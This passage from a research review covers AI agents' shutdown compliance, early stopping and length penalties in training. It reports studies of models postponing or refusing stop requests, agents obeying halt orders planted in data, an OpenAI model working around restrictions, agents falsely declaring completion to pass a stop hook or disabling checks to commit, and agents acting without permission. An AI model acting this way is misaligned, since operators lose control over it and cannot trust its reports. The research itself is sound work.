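Google DeepMind concludes that the experiment gives little evidence of a wish to survive, which is compatible with a drive to finish the task. Unclear instructions could cause resistance only because the model gave the maths task some weight, and clear instructions specified how much weight to give it. In the comments, a critic argued that this is the reasoning that worries safety researchers, because a model that sees shutdown as an obstacle to its present task will see it as an obstacle to almost any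 task. One of the researchers replied that a goal people supply in the instructions is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task, because people can add that shutdown comes first. The researcher also expected resistance to be stronger if training had instilled the goal.

The models may not have interpreted the shutdown as real. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning, and in 89% of the smaller set with one, Gemini's output included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One researcher compared Gemini's position to that of someone in an escape room who hears that taking the key will end the game early.

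If unfinished work makes agents disobey, they should be more willing to turn down a task than to abandon one. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested both situations with models that are now old. When a server displayed a notice asking AI agents to stay out, GPT-4o-mini always withdrew, and GPT-4o withdrew more than half the time. In another experiment, each model received a message telling it to stop while it was partway through a server health check, and neither ever stopped.

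The models kept working partly because they overlooked the message. They mentioned it in none of 20 runs when it appeared in the output of a command, and in all 20 when it appeared in the conversation. Even then, they ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the job. But Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time in the same test, so unfinished work doesn't always prevent an agent from stopping.

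### Stop requests inserted into recorded work

A much broader test of newer models comes from Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, a group that includes Thornley. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a record of an agent working on a task and cut it off at some point.
2. Insert a request to shut down.
3. Show the shortened record to a model as if it were the model's own work so far, and record its response.

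The model could stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. It could also check a digital signature first, showing that the request came from its operator. The researchers counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or proposed more work on the task. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, or 63,000 tests in all.

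Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents).

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
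| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, the models stopped in 90.3% of the tests. In another 6.0%, they gave empty or malformed replies that neither stopped nor continued the task. On the other two collections, they stopped in about 97% of the tests.

These results count against the simplest version of the worry, that any agent able to do long and difficult work resists interruption. Grok 4.6 almost always stopped, although Grok 4 had resisted stopping more than any other model in the maths experiment. The two tests are too different to show that the newer model is easier to stop in general.

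The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate the probability that each record came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged at least 95% for the two benchmarks and 79% for SWE-chat once the record included the shutdown request. The researchers also note that their method can't detect an agent that prevents its operator from sending a shutdown request.

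### Reasons, and the point at which the request arrives

A separate model sorted agents' explanations for not stopping into categories. The table shows the main categories as shares of the non-compliant responses in each collection.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
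| The request is a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| Agrees to stop but selects "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| None given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

The first three rows all concern finishing the task and together account for 28% to 35% of non-compliance in each collection. The true share could be higher, because many agents continued without giving a reason, or lower, because a stated reason may not be the real one.

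Some of the apparent disobedience was probably confusion. Qwen's highest rate of failing to stop on SWE-chat was 18.2%, in response to a plain request to stop. In nearly half of the explained failures on that request, most of them Qwen's, the agent agreed to stop but picked the wrong option.

Doubts about who sent the request don't explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the agent had checked the request's signature and found it valid. In one test, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it.

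Agents seem to respond to the authority behind a stop request as well as to the value of the remaining work. One of the six messages told the agent that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use its changes, which removed the point of finishing. This message had the lowest non-compliance rate in all three collections, between 0.3% and 1.1%. But a message saying that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt did almost as well on SWE-chat, at 0.4%, even though it didn't say the task was cancelled.

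An agent that maximises reward has more to lose from a stop the closer it is to finishing. In the earlier five-step example, the remaining net gain rises from 5 at the start to 9 before the last step. The SWE-bench results roughly fit this pattern. Non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recorded run to 1.2% in the last, and DeepSeek's rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. Claims to be nearly finished also became more common.

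On Terminal-Bench, however, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% near the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Much of the fall came from Qwen, which often dismissed early requests as suspicious but rarely did so later. On SWE-chat the rate hardly changed. Counting messages is also a crude way to measure how far along a task is, because half the messages can pass before an agent has fixed anything.

### When agents can't check who is asking

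Biyani and colleagues also ran the six requests on the two benchmarks without signatures or any way to check them. On average, agents disobeyed in about 7% of tests on SWE-bench and 17% on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5 had never disobeyed signed requests on Terminal-Bench, but without signatures it disobeyed in 23.0% of tests there, and Qwen disobeyed in 47.5%.

Part of this increase comes from the scoring, because these tests counted every reply that didn't choose to stop as non-compliant. The share of stops, which is a fairer comparison, fell from about 97% to 93% on SWE-bench and from 90% to 83% on Terminal-Bench. By contrast, DeepSeek stopped more often without signatures on Terminal-Bench, in 93.3% of tests compared with 71.5% with them.

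It also isn't clear that checking the signature is what made agents stop. GPT-5.6-Sol checked it in only 7% of the Terminal-Bench tests and still stopped in nearly all of them. The signed version came with longer instructions on how to respond to a shutdown request, and these may have helped by themselves, as clearer instructions did in the maths experiment.

In 77% of the non-compliant cases without signatures, the agent continued the task without refusing or asking for more time. An operator who watched only for open refusals would miss most of the non-compliance.

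### Why a budget warning can make an agent hurry

Among requests without signatures, agents most often disobeyed one that warned them they had used 95% of their token budget and then ordered them to stop immediately. They disobeyed it in 20.6% of tests on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, Kimi, DeepSeek and Gemini each disobeyed it in about 40% of tests, while Grok and GPT-5.6-Sol never did.

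The message combines an order to stop with the fact that the agent has used 95% of its budget. That fact alone would be a good reason to keep working, because an agent that expects the harness to cut it off when the budget runs out can use the remaining tokens to apply a fix or submit what it has. With a budget of 200,000 tokens, the last 10,000 might be enough for a short repair. An agent that gives more weight to the number than to the order treats the message as a deadline. In one of the signed tests, Kimi responded that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

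Training may encourage this reading. An agent that hasn't submitted anything when the harness cuts it off often scores nothing, so a model trained under such limits could learn to speed up when it sees its budget is low. Biyani and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they classify only a minority of the refusals as reactions to a deadline. For the budget warning on SWE-bench with signatures, 13.7% of refusals were classified this way, and in another 23.5% the agent wrote that its work was nearly finished.

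An agent that mistakes a stop request for a deadline might work harder, as the agent that could choose between a slow and a fast mode did when the penalty on time was higher. It might also cut corners to finish in time. The experiment doesn't show which would happen, because it recorded only the agent's reply and blocked further work. Operators who want an agent to stop could avoid the problem by leaving the budget out of the message.

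### Agents that stop for the wrong request

An agent can also fail by stopping when it shouldn't. Agents read files, web pages and database results written by strangers, any of which can contain text that looks like an order. Biyani and colleagues hid the emergency-halt message in data that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. Each model received 32 hidden requests and had no way to verify them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26, and Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none.

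The researchers observe that the models that obeyed genuine requests most often were also the easiest to stop with a planted one. But their figures for genuine requests cover all six messages, while every planted request used the emergency-halt wording. Their detailed results allow genuine and planted requests to be compared using only that wording.

| Model | Stopped for genuine requests, all six messages | Stopped for genuine requests, emergency halt only | Stopped for planted requests, emergency halt |
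|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 100% | 81% |
| Grok 4.6 | 93% | 100% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96% | 100% | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | 71% | 100% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93% | 100% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 77% | 96% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 53% | 82% | 0% |

When genuine and planted stop requests have the same wording, the trade-off between obeying the genuine ones and ignoring the planted ones mostly disappears. Six of the seven models stopped for at least 96% of the genuine requests, but their rates for planted ones ranged from 3% to 81%. Fable 5 stopped readily for its operator and still ignored orders hidden in a file. It probably distinguishes the two by where the message appears, since it has no signature to check. The samples are small, with 50 genuine and 32 planted requests per model, and an attacker who studied a particular model could write a more convincing order.

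An agent that stops for planted orders finishes less work. Suppose the operator tries to stop 10 of 1,000 runs, and planted orders appear in 20 others. At the rates in the table, Gemini would stop for all 10 of the operator's orders, but would also abandon about 16 jobs because of planted ones. Qwen would abandon no jobs because of planted orders, but would keep working after about 2 of the operator's. If planted orders were rarer, Gemini would abandon fewer jobs without working any harder.

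Qwen's higher rate of disobedience is therefore weak evidence about its effort. Qwen may be more likely to persist until a task is finished or to treat unexpected messages as untrustworthy, and either tendency would make it ignore planted requests. Biyani and colleagues didn't measure how many tokens the models would have used, how carefully they would have checked their work or how much of the task they would have completed. They requested only medium reasoning for every model on the two benchmarks. Testing whether readiness to stop affects effort would require training one model to stop more reliably and comparing its work on uninterrupted tasks before and after the training.

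### Training with nobody to return to

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a 2026 essay, suggests that a drive to finish might come from how developers set up reinforcement learning. It concerns agents that keep trying after they have run out of legitimate ideas, when a person would go back and admit to being stuck.

Training tasks often have no user to report to. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that has tried everything it knows on a coding problem. If it reports that it is stuck, nobody reads the report and the scoring program gives it no reward, so only further attempts can earn one. For example, if further work has a 1% chance of success and success earns a reward of 10, the expected reward is 0.1 for continuing and 0 for reporting.

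A developer can add tasks that reward an honest report. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that its task is impossible, and that reporting an impossible task correctly brings a reward of 1. Reporting is then worth 0.9, far more than the 0.1 from continuing. The essay describes two reasons why this may not be enough:

- **Most impossible tasks are quick to recognise.** An agent might look for a file that doesn't exist and report the problem within a few steps. If no training task turns out to be impossible only after millions of tokens, the agent can learn to report failure early in a run but never late.
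- **Different suppliers reward different behaviour.** One supplier's tasks may reward the agent for asking a question, another's may penalise it, and a third's may have no simulated user at all. An agent that can't tell which kind of task it faces does best on average by pressing on with the work.

The author calls these ideas speculative and admits having no direct evidence that simulated users are sloppy or inconsistent. One indirect argument is that people report very different experiences with the same models, which would make sense if some people's requests resemble training tasks with a good simulated user and others' don't. The author expects that a team of four to ten people could settle the question in a month or two if allowed to examine a tenth or a fifth of a company's training tasks.

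The results on stop requests limit this explanation. Models stopped for more than 90% of signed requests, so they haven't learned to keep going under all circumstances. If the essay is right, they have probably learned only not to give up on their own. An agent could then keep working on a hopeless task for hours and still stop at once when its operator tells it to.

A second objection is that the same generation of models often stops early and reports success. The Redwood Research essay attributes such misbehaviour mainly to how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. The two explanations are compatible. A scoring program that can't read an admission of failure may still accept a false claim of success, so an agent trained on it would learn to claim success instead of admitting failure. Adding long training tasks that reward an honest report could help show whether the absence of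 a user matters. If it does, agents trained on those tasks should admit failure more often late in a run. Researchers could also measure whether these agents work less hard on tasks that can be solved.

### Persistence in models built for long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. The model disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics, but during limited use inside the company it also took actions that nobody had authorised. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying to get past it.

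One model found a significant improvement on a public research benchmark, then spent an hour getting around a restriction to publish the result where one set of instructions told it to. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. This case supports the idea that what makes an agent work hard can also make it hard to stop, but it is one anecdote, and the model differed from its predecessors in many ways.

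OpenAI paused access to the model and restored it in a limited form after making several changes. The company's models had become worse at remembering their instructions as runs grew longer, so one change was to train this model to remember them. It then kept to its limits for longer, which suggests that forgetting was part of the problem, alongside a drive to finish. If so, developers could correct some of this behaviour without making the model less persistent. OpenAI doesn't report whether the changes affected how hard the model worked.

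The company also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it, so stopping no longer depends only on the model complying. Munirathinam tested a very simple version of this, in which the harness ended the run as soon as it detected a stop signal. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, while a request that left the decision to the agent worked 23% of the time on the same task. An enforced stop doesn't change how hard the agent works before it takes effect.

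Many organisations lack such a stop when they need one. *The Law of Stop* used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. In incidents involving agents where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was usually the technical means to carry it out. Those means are harder to build for a persistent agent, because it may keep testing a barrier that a less persistent one would leave alone.

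## Why current agents stop early and leave work undone

Some agents keep working after an operator tells them to stop, but agents of the same generation also quit tasks early without being told to. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on misaligned models, often saw Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 quit early when he used them for large research and programming projects. He isn't a typical user, because he often leaves agents unsupervised on tasks that are hard to check, where he expects such problems to be most common. Some people have told him that these problems are milder in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

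### Stopping against instructions

Greenblatt gave some agents exact conditions for stopping. They checked the conditions, found them unmet, and stopped anyway, with an excuse that made no sense or contradicted his instructions. This tended to happen after a stretch without much progress, even when the agent only had to improve a score it could easily measure. He reports that agents made further progress when he had them continue, so they hadn't reached the limit of their ability.

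Agents also left out parts of the work. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. In another case, asked to make a program run asynchronously, so that it could do other things while waiting for a slow operation, the agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they tested had changed. According to Redwood Research, the models mostly skipped parts that were difficult, likely to go wrong, and hard to check automatically.

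Greenblatt writes that after a certain point in a run, the agent behaved as if it were desperate to exit, though it didn't sound desperate, and kept making up excuses. If he gave it more work, it did as little as possible and often left something out unless he explicitly confirmed he wanted it. So its effort stayed low even after he had kept it from stopping. If the agent had been slacking only because it was about to finish, a new assignment should have restored its effort. A shared cause of stopping and low effort explains this better, although the agent may have expected each new assignment to be the last.

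The model typically answered immediately that it hadn't completed the full instructions when asked whether it had. This suggests it could identify unfinished work, at least when prompted to check.

Greenblatt's attempts to keep agents working also show how stopping and effort interact. He told them to overcome their bias towards stopping early, but they often ignored him. He then required them to go through a checklist and have a second agent review the work. When the reviewer found something missing, the first agent sometimes blamed time constraints that didn't exist. Finally, he added a "stop hook", a program that kept the run going until the agent wrote a set sentence saying it had thoroughly completed the task. The agent sometimes wrote this sentence even though it hadn't done so.

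Opus 4.6 skipped parts of the task without a very thorough checklist, but adding one made the overall results worse because the model spent too long on unproductive checks. Making it harder to stop increased total effort but didn't direct it to the missing work. Greenblatt got better results by splitting projects into smaller tasks and having a separate agent look for gaps, which he then assigned to a new agent with an empty memory. This got more of the project done without making any single agent more likely to continue.

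### Five possible causes

Greenblatt suggests five causes for the early stopping. Each has different implications for how hard an agent works before it stops.

He suspects that **length penalties** in training have given agents a drive to finish that overrides instructions. On tasks like his, an agent in training would probably have scored best by stopping sooner than he wants, because further progress is hard to measure while the penalty always applies. This stopping rule suits an agent that is penalized for each step, but the trained agent keeps following it when there is no penalty. If the penalty counts tokens, effort should be low from the start, since reasoning less in each step saves tokens, as does ending the run early. The agent should also skip the parts of the task that add least to its measured score, which fits the omissions Greenblatt saw.

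Agents may also stop early to avoid **running out of context**. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. When the window fills up, some harnesses end the run, while others use compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a summary. Either can ruin a task, so a model may have learned to finish before the window fills. If so, the agent should work normally for most of the run and then rush, and a larger window should delay the rush.

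The third explanation combines **unreliable decisions with a selection effect**. A single mistaken decision to stop ends the run, whereas mistakenly deciding to do more only adds some work. Suppose an agent decides at 50 points whether to continue, with a 2% chance of wrongly stopping at each. Its chance of reaching the end is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Such an agent would work at full effort until it stopped and would have no reason to avoid hard parts. Greenblatt doubts that this explains most of what he saw, because agents stopped early even when he strongly demanded thoroughness, and he hadn't seen them become unreasonably thorough by mistake.

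**Claims of completion can also spread** when several copies of a model share a project. One copy finishes its part and writes in the shared notes that the whole project is complete, and later copies believe the note despite evidence against it. The first copy may have worked hard, but the later ones would do little from the start. Removing the note should restore their effort. Greenblatt wonders why the opposite claim, that much work remains, doesn't spread the same way. Perhaps agents who read a false claim of unfinished work look for the work and find none, while those who read a false claim of completion are less likely to look.

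Finally, **training against endless loops** may have taught models to leave any situation that resembles being stuck. An agent with this habit would work normally while its results improved, then quit after a few similar attempts. That fits the stops that followed a stretch without progress, but it wouldn't explain why an agent skipped a part it had never tried.

People who replied to Greenblatt suggested other causes. One had heard that graders commonly check only part of a training task. An agent trained this way would likely work hard on the parts it expects the grader to check and neglect the rest, much as Fu suggested. Another thought that models had learned a sense of narrative completion from human writing before any reinforcement learning. If so, an agent stops when its work so far reads like a finished story, and its effort before that point might be normal. A third pointed out that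 models probably see far more short documents and short training runs than long ones, which would make the late part of a long run unfamiliar.

More than one of these causes could contribute. Greenblatt's examples include both low effort from the first step, which suggests length penalties or partial grading, and sudden changes late in the run, which suggest the context limit.

### Wrapping up as the context fills

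The context explanation has the most support from developers, who call the behaviour "context anxiety". The term refers only to what a model does, not to feelings. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes the behaviour in the company's coding agent, Devin. When Sonnet 4.5 estimated that its context window was nearly full, it began taking shortcuts and leaving tasks incomplete, even when it had plenty of room. Its estimates of how many tokens it had left were very precise but consistently too low.

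Telling the model at the start of the prompt to keep going wasn't enough, so the developers repeated the reminder at the end. They also gave the model a context window of one million tokens but allowed it to use only 200,000. The model then behaved normally, because it seemed to have far more space than it needed.

This comes close to the test for a common cause. When the developers changed how much space the model appeared to have, both the early endings and the shortcuts went away. The model's skills hadn't changed, so its belief about the remaining space probably affected both. Cognition didn't publish figures, which would have made the evidence stronger.

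Total tokens would have been a misleading measure of effort here. Sonnet 4.5 wrote more summaries and notes for itself when its context window was shorter, and in some runs it used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

Anthropic, which makes the model, describes the same behaviour in an account of building software with long-running agents. Compaction didn't stop it in Sonnet 4.5, so the developers had to clear the context entirely and start a new agent with written notes from the last one. They report that the behaviour largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, so they stopped clearing the context.

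Greenblatt, however, often saw Opus 4.5 finish just before it ran out of context. The difference may come from how each harness divided the work. Anthropic's agent built one feature at a time, and a separate agent tested the result and sent back failures. Greenblatt saw early stopping most often on large tasks that he hadn't split up. A harness that supplies small tasks and outside checks could hide a tendency the model still has. Anthropic's prompting guide warns that Claude may try to wrap up as it nears its context limit, and includes a sample instruction not to stop early because of the token budget.

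Opus 4.6 fits the explanation less well. Its context window holds a million tokens, but Redwood Research estimates that it tends to start cutting work short at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000. The model may have learned to stop early when it was trained with shorter windows. Or the limit may matter less than the amount of work already done, in which case enlarging the window would eventually stop helping.

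### Giving up on puzzles that fit

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give up for lack of space when they have enough. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the hardest puzzles, with 12 disks, needed 4,095. The solutions to all the puzzles fitted within the models' token limits.

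The researchers gave 270 puzzles to six models and used a panel of other models to look for claims that the task was too long or beyond the model's capacity. They then separated the failures where the model made such a claim and gave up from those where it tried and got the answer wrong.

| Model | Failures from giving up | Failures after trying |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 26.6% |
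| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

Sonnet 3.7 mostly failed because it didn't try, while Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed even though it tried. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would hide this difference. These are old models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

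When a model wrote that it lacked space, its accuracy was 15% lower. But successful attempts with such statements used 54% more tokens than successful attempts without them. A model that was more likely to quit therefore didn't always do less work.

Igbinedion and colleagues think that models give up because they misjudge the length of the task. After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens the solution had required. Models that had expressed doubts overestimated by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. But a 24% error seems too small to explain the quitting, since a puzzle that needed half the available tokens would appear to need 62%, which still fits. Quitting may also cause part of the error. A model that gives up has used few tokens, so its estimate will look too high if it gives the length of the full solution.

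The researchers collected correct solutions, removed any in which the model had expressed doubts about space, and trained a model on the reasoning in the rest. The trained model expressed such doubts less than half as often. It was also more accurate than a model trained on all the correct solutions, so the extra accuracy probably came from leaving out the solutions that contained doubts. Training can apparently make a model less likely to quit and improve its work at the same time, at least on a puzzle it was already able to solve.

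### Quitting after trying and quitting without trying

The agent that treated a blocked commit as a success after finding 258 errors was part of a larger experiment. The researchers ran the agent, which used Qwen-3-Coder-30B, 100 times on each of three versions of the same Python package, with 10, 51 and 258 errors. They judged the results from the agent's files and commands rather than its closing message. The agent could fix the errors and commit, commit through a workaround such as disabling the check, or quit without committing.

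| Out of 100 runs at each level | 10 errors | 51 errors | 258 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit without committing | 58 | 64 | 76 |
| Share of those that had made no edits | 2% | 78% | 93% |
| Median steps before quitting | 56 | 20 | 17 |
| Commits through a workaround | 25 | 33 | 22 |
| Honest commits | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Agents quit in 58 runs with 10 errors and in 76 runs with 258 errors, but they did much less work before quitting when there were more errors. With 10 errors, 57 of the 58 had edited the code, and half of them had worked for at least 56 steps. With 258 errors, only 5 of the 76 had edited anything, and the typical agent quit after installing the check and seeing the list of errors.

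Quitting is a poor sign of low effort, because an agent that quits after 56 steps of repairs may have reached the limit of its ability. An agent that quits without making any edits hasn't found out whether it could do the job. The edits distinguish the two cases because they show whether the agent began the work.

The researchers had expected the model to cheat more when a task looked harder. Workaround commits didn't rise, though with 100 runs per level the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 19 percentage points or more. In this model, giving up and cheating seem to be separate responses to a difficult task.

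They describe the quitting as a reflex. The model read the error count but never estimated how much work the repairs would take. Its reaction had some basis, since each error took about one line to fix and 258 errors did mean more work than 10.

When promised partial credit, 41 of 100 agents began repairs. Only 2 did with no notice about grading, and about as few did under the all-or-nothing notice. A reflex triggered only by the count shouldn't depend on how the work is graded. Workaround commits stayed at 12 under both notices. None of the agents finished, though 18 of those promised partial credit ran out of steps in the middle of repairs. One ended with a single error remaining, according to its score. There were probably more, because the remaining error was in the syntax, and the checker usually can't look for other errors until that is fixed.

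The stopping rule predicts this result, because with partial credit some of the gain comes sooner. But the partial-credit notice also defined the score as the share of errors fixed, which may have made it clearer to the model that its job was to fix errors. The model's own words don't show which explanation is right. It mentioned grading in only 7 of the runs with partial credit, compared with 19 of the others, where it did less work.

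The experiment covers one model, which doesn't reason at length before acting. Each run was also limited to 100 steps, too few to repair all 258 errors. The limit explains why no agent finished, but not why so many quit after about 17 steps.

### What the agent expects the grader to check

The type-error task comes from an earlier investigation, mainly of the reasoning model DeepSeek V4 Pro, into why models "task-game", meaning they appear to complete a task without doing so. Given 258 errors, DeepSeek left them unfixed in 69 of 100 runs, usually after writing a check that examined only the files in the current commit. Qwen mostly quit when it met the same obstacle, so the size of a task doesn't by itself determine whether an agent gives up or pretends to succeed.

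The researchers then told DeepSeek that its check would be reviewed. The workarounds became less common, with a smaller drop when the reviewer was a simple text-matching program than when it was a senior engineer. In its reasoning, the model speculated about what each reviewer would look at. This gives some experimental support to Fu's claim that agents match their work to the grader they imagine, but it doesn't show whether a stricter grader also makes them work longer.

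In a task with one faulty test that no honest solution could pass, DeepSeek cheated much more under all-or-nothing grading than when it could earn credit for the other tests. On a different task, partial credit made Qwen work more but didn't change how much it cheated. The tasks differ too much to attribute the difference in cheating to the models alone.

An agent can also stop because it concludes, without good evidence, that it has succeeded. In another test, DeepSeek had to make a web page load in under 150 milliseconds on a machine that sometimes ran slowly. It never measured a time below the limit, but it calculated that the page would pass on a less busy machine and marked the work as ready. It did so in 73 of 96 runs, and in 55 of 57 when a message warned that an automatic test would now check the speed. If it had been trying to avoid detection, the warning should have made it more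 cautious. It behaved more like an agent that stops when it judges its work good enough, and that overestimates how good the work is.

### Do models come to want to stop?

Greenblatt raises the possibility that length penalties make models vaguely like the Meeseeks, cartoon creatures that work only so that they can vanish. He suggests that in the short run, developers might see AIs that seek shutdown more than they avoid it. He would expect a model to avoid shutdown in situations where further work usually brought more reward than penalty in training, and to favour shutdown in other situations. He isn't sure that drives tied to particular situations are the right way to think about it. If models do strongly prefer not to continue, he thinks that could be a concern for their welfare.

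Stopping early isn't enough to show such a wish. An agent that ends its run also avoids the remaining work, so its choice could reflect a preference for ending, a preference for not working, or neither. One commenter replying to Greenblatt thinks instead that models prefer to keep existing but to move at some point into a restful state in which they aren't attempting any task.

A test could separate the two views by letting an agent choose between ending its run and continuing with nothing to do. An agent that wants to stop would end the run, while one that wants rest would stay. Both might skimp on their tasks. But the bargain that Goldstein and Robinson propose, in which a developer offers an agent an early end to its run, wouldn't work on the second agent because that isn't what it wants.

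A developer of weather-forecasting models replied with examples of the opposite tendency in the same Claude models. When he asked Opus 4.6 to prepare a script and said he would run it himself on another machine, the model started looking for a free processor to launch it. Another time, an agent running on Opus 4.6 proposed a plan and asked whether it sounded good. He said he was busy and wished it goodbye, and the agent took this as permission to go ahead. A colleague's agent, apparently running on Opus 4.5, found that a software library lacked a feature, so it copied the library, changed it and published the change without asking.

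He suspects that developers trained so hard against the old problem of agents giving up that they created a bias towards action. The investigation into task-gaming similarly found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash frequently kept trying to speed up the page after a message announced that the project was cancelled and needed no further work. DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that it was very close to the target and would try one more thing.

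A single level of laziness can't explain both kinds of behaviour. The agents seem quick to take an obvious next step but slow to pursue work whose benefit is distant or hard to see. In the weather examples, one more command would produce a visible result, and DeepSeek was only a few milliseconds from its target. Greenblatt's agents stopped on large projects after progress had stalled. If this pattern holds more widely, whether an agent continues depends more on how much the next step appears to achieve than on a general tendency to stop or carry on.

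### Is an agent that tires safer?

One commenter argued that the tendency to stop early makes AI safer on balance and that developers shouldn't hurry to remove it, because, other things being equal, something that gets tired is less dangerous than something that doesn't. The commenter also took it as encouraging evidence that satisficers may arise more naturally from training than maximisers.

Greenblatt disagreed, though he accepted that the tendency doesn't add much risk in its present form. He sees it mainly as evidence that training rewards the wrong things, which could cause worse problems later. The tendency also makes models less useful. The effect is slightly larger on tasks that are hard to check, which Redwood Research says include much of safety research. If a model does less than it could, people need a more capable one to get the same useful work, and the risks grow with capability.

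The commenter's argument depends on agents tiring of harmful plans as readily as useful ones. If agents mostly quit when progress stalls, they wouldn't tire of a harmful plan that was going well. The tendency to quit can also work against human control, as when Greenblatt's agents made false declarations to get past the stop hook. An operator who wants short runs can set a limit in the harness, which doesn't depend on the agent's reasons for stopping.

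Developers may remove the tendency to stop early whichever side is right, because customers want finished work. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problems he describes would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He was more confident that agents would stop less often for no good reason than that they would oversell their results less. Agents might then work longer but report what they achieved just as unreliably.

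## What ends a reasoning model's thinking

Greenblatt suspects that length penalties taught agents to quit early. Such penalties are easiest to study in reasoning models, which are language models that write out their thinking before they answer. The model ends its thinking and moves on to the answer by producing a special end-of-thinking marker. This marker is a token like any other, so the model gives it some probability of coming next at each point in the text. If the model had a 1% chance of picking the marker at the end of every sentence, it would think for 100 sentences on average, and at 2% it would think for 50.

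An agent built on a reasoning model can think before each action, so the length of its thinking is part of how intensely it works. A signal that ends each thought sooner makes the agent work less intensely by definition. Whether the same signal would also make the agent end its run sooner is an open question.

### How a length penalty changes the marker's probability

To study length penalties in a simple form, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained models with the formula

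reward = y − L / L_max.

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the reasoning in tokens, and L_max is the longest reasoning allowed in training. If the limit is 16,000 tokens, another 1,600 tokens reduce the reward by 0.1. By the general stopping rule, they are worth generating only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

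The training algorithm has the model attempt each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Four attempts at one question might score as follows:

| Attempt | Reward | Score relative to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.75 | +1.34 |
| Correct, 12,000 tokens | 0.25 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.25 | −0.45 |
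| Wrong, 12,000 tokens | −0.75 | −1.34 |

The algorithm makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and the tokens in other attempts less likely. The marker is one of these tokens, so the model becomes more likely to stop thinking where the short correct attempt stopped. But the sentences before the marker also become more likely. The formula equally rewards choosing the marker earlier, writing tersely and leaving out checks, so it affects both stopping and intensity.

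If every attempt at a question is wrong, their scores differ only because of length. If the two wrong attempts in the table were the only attempts, the shorter would score +1 and the longer −1, so the training would reward the model for giving up sooner on questions it can't solve.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common alternative that gives a reward of 1 − γL for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer of any length, where L is the number of tokens used and γ is the penalty per token. But *PACE* (2026) derives that a correct solution earns more than an instant wrong answer only when γ is below 1/L. At a γ of 1/10,000, a correct solution of 12,000 tokens earns −0.2, so the model earns more by failing immediately. Lowering γ below 1/12,000 fixes this, but then 500 wasted tokens on an easy problem lower the reward by only about 0.04.

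One solution is to vary the length penalty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) applies it only when the output nears the maximum length, and weakens it for correct answers to problems the model rarely solves.

### What shorter thinking costs

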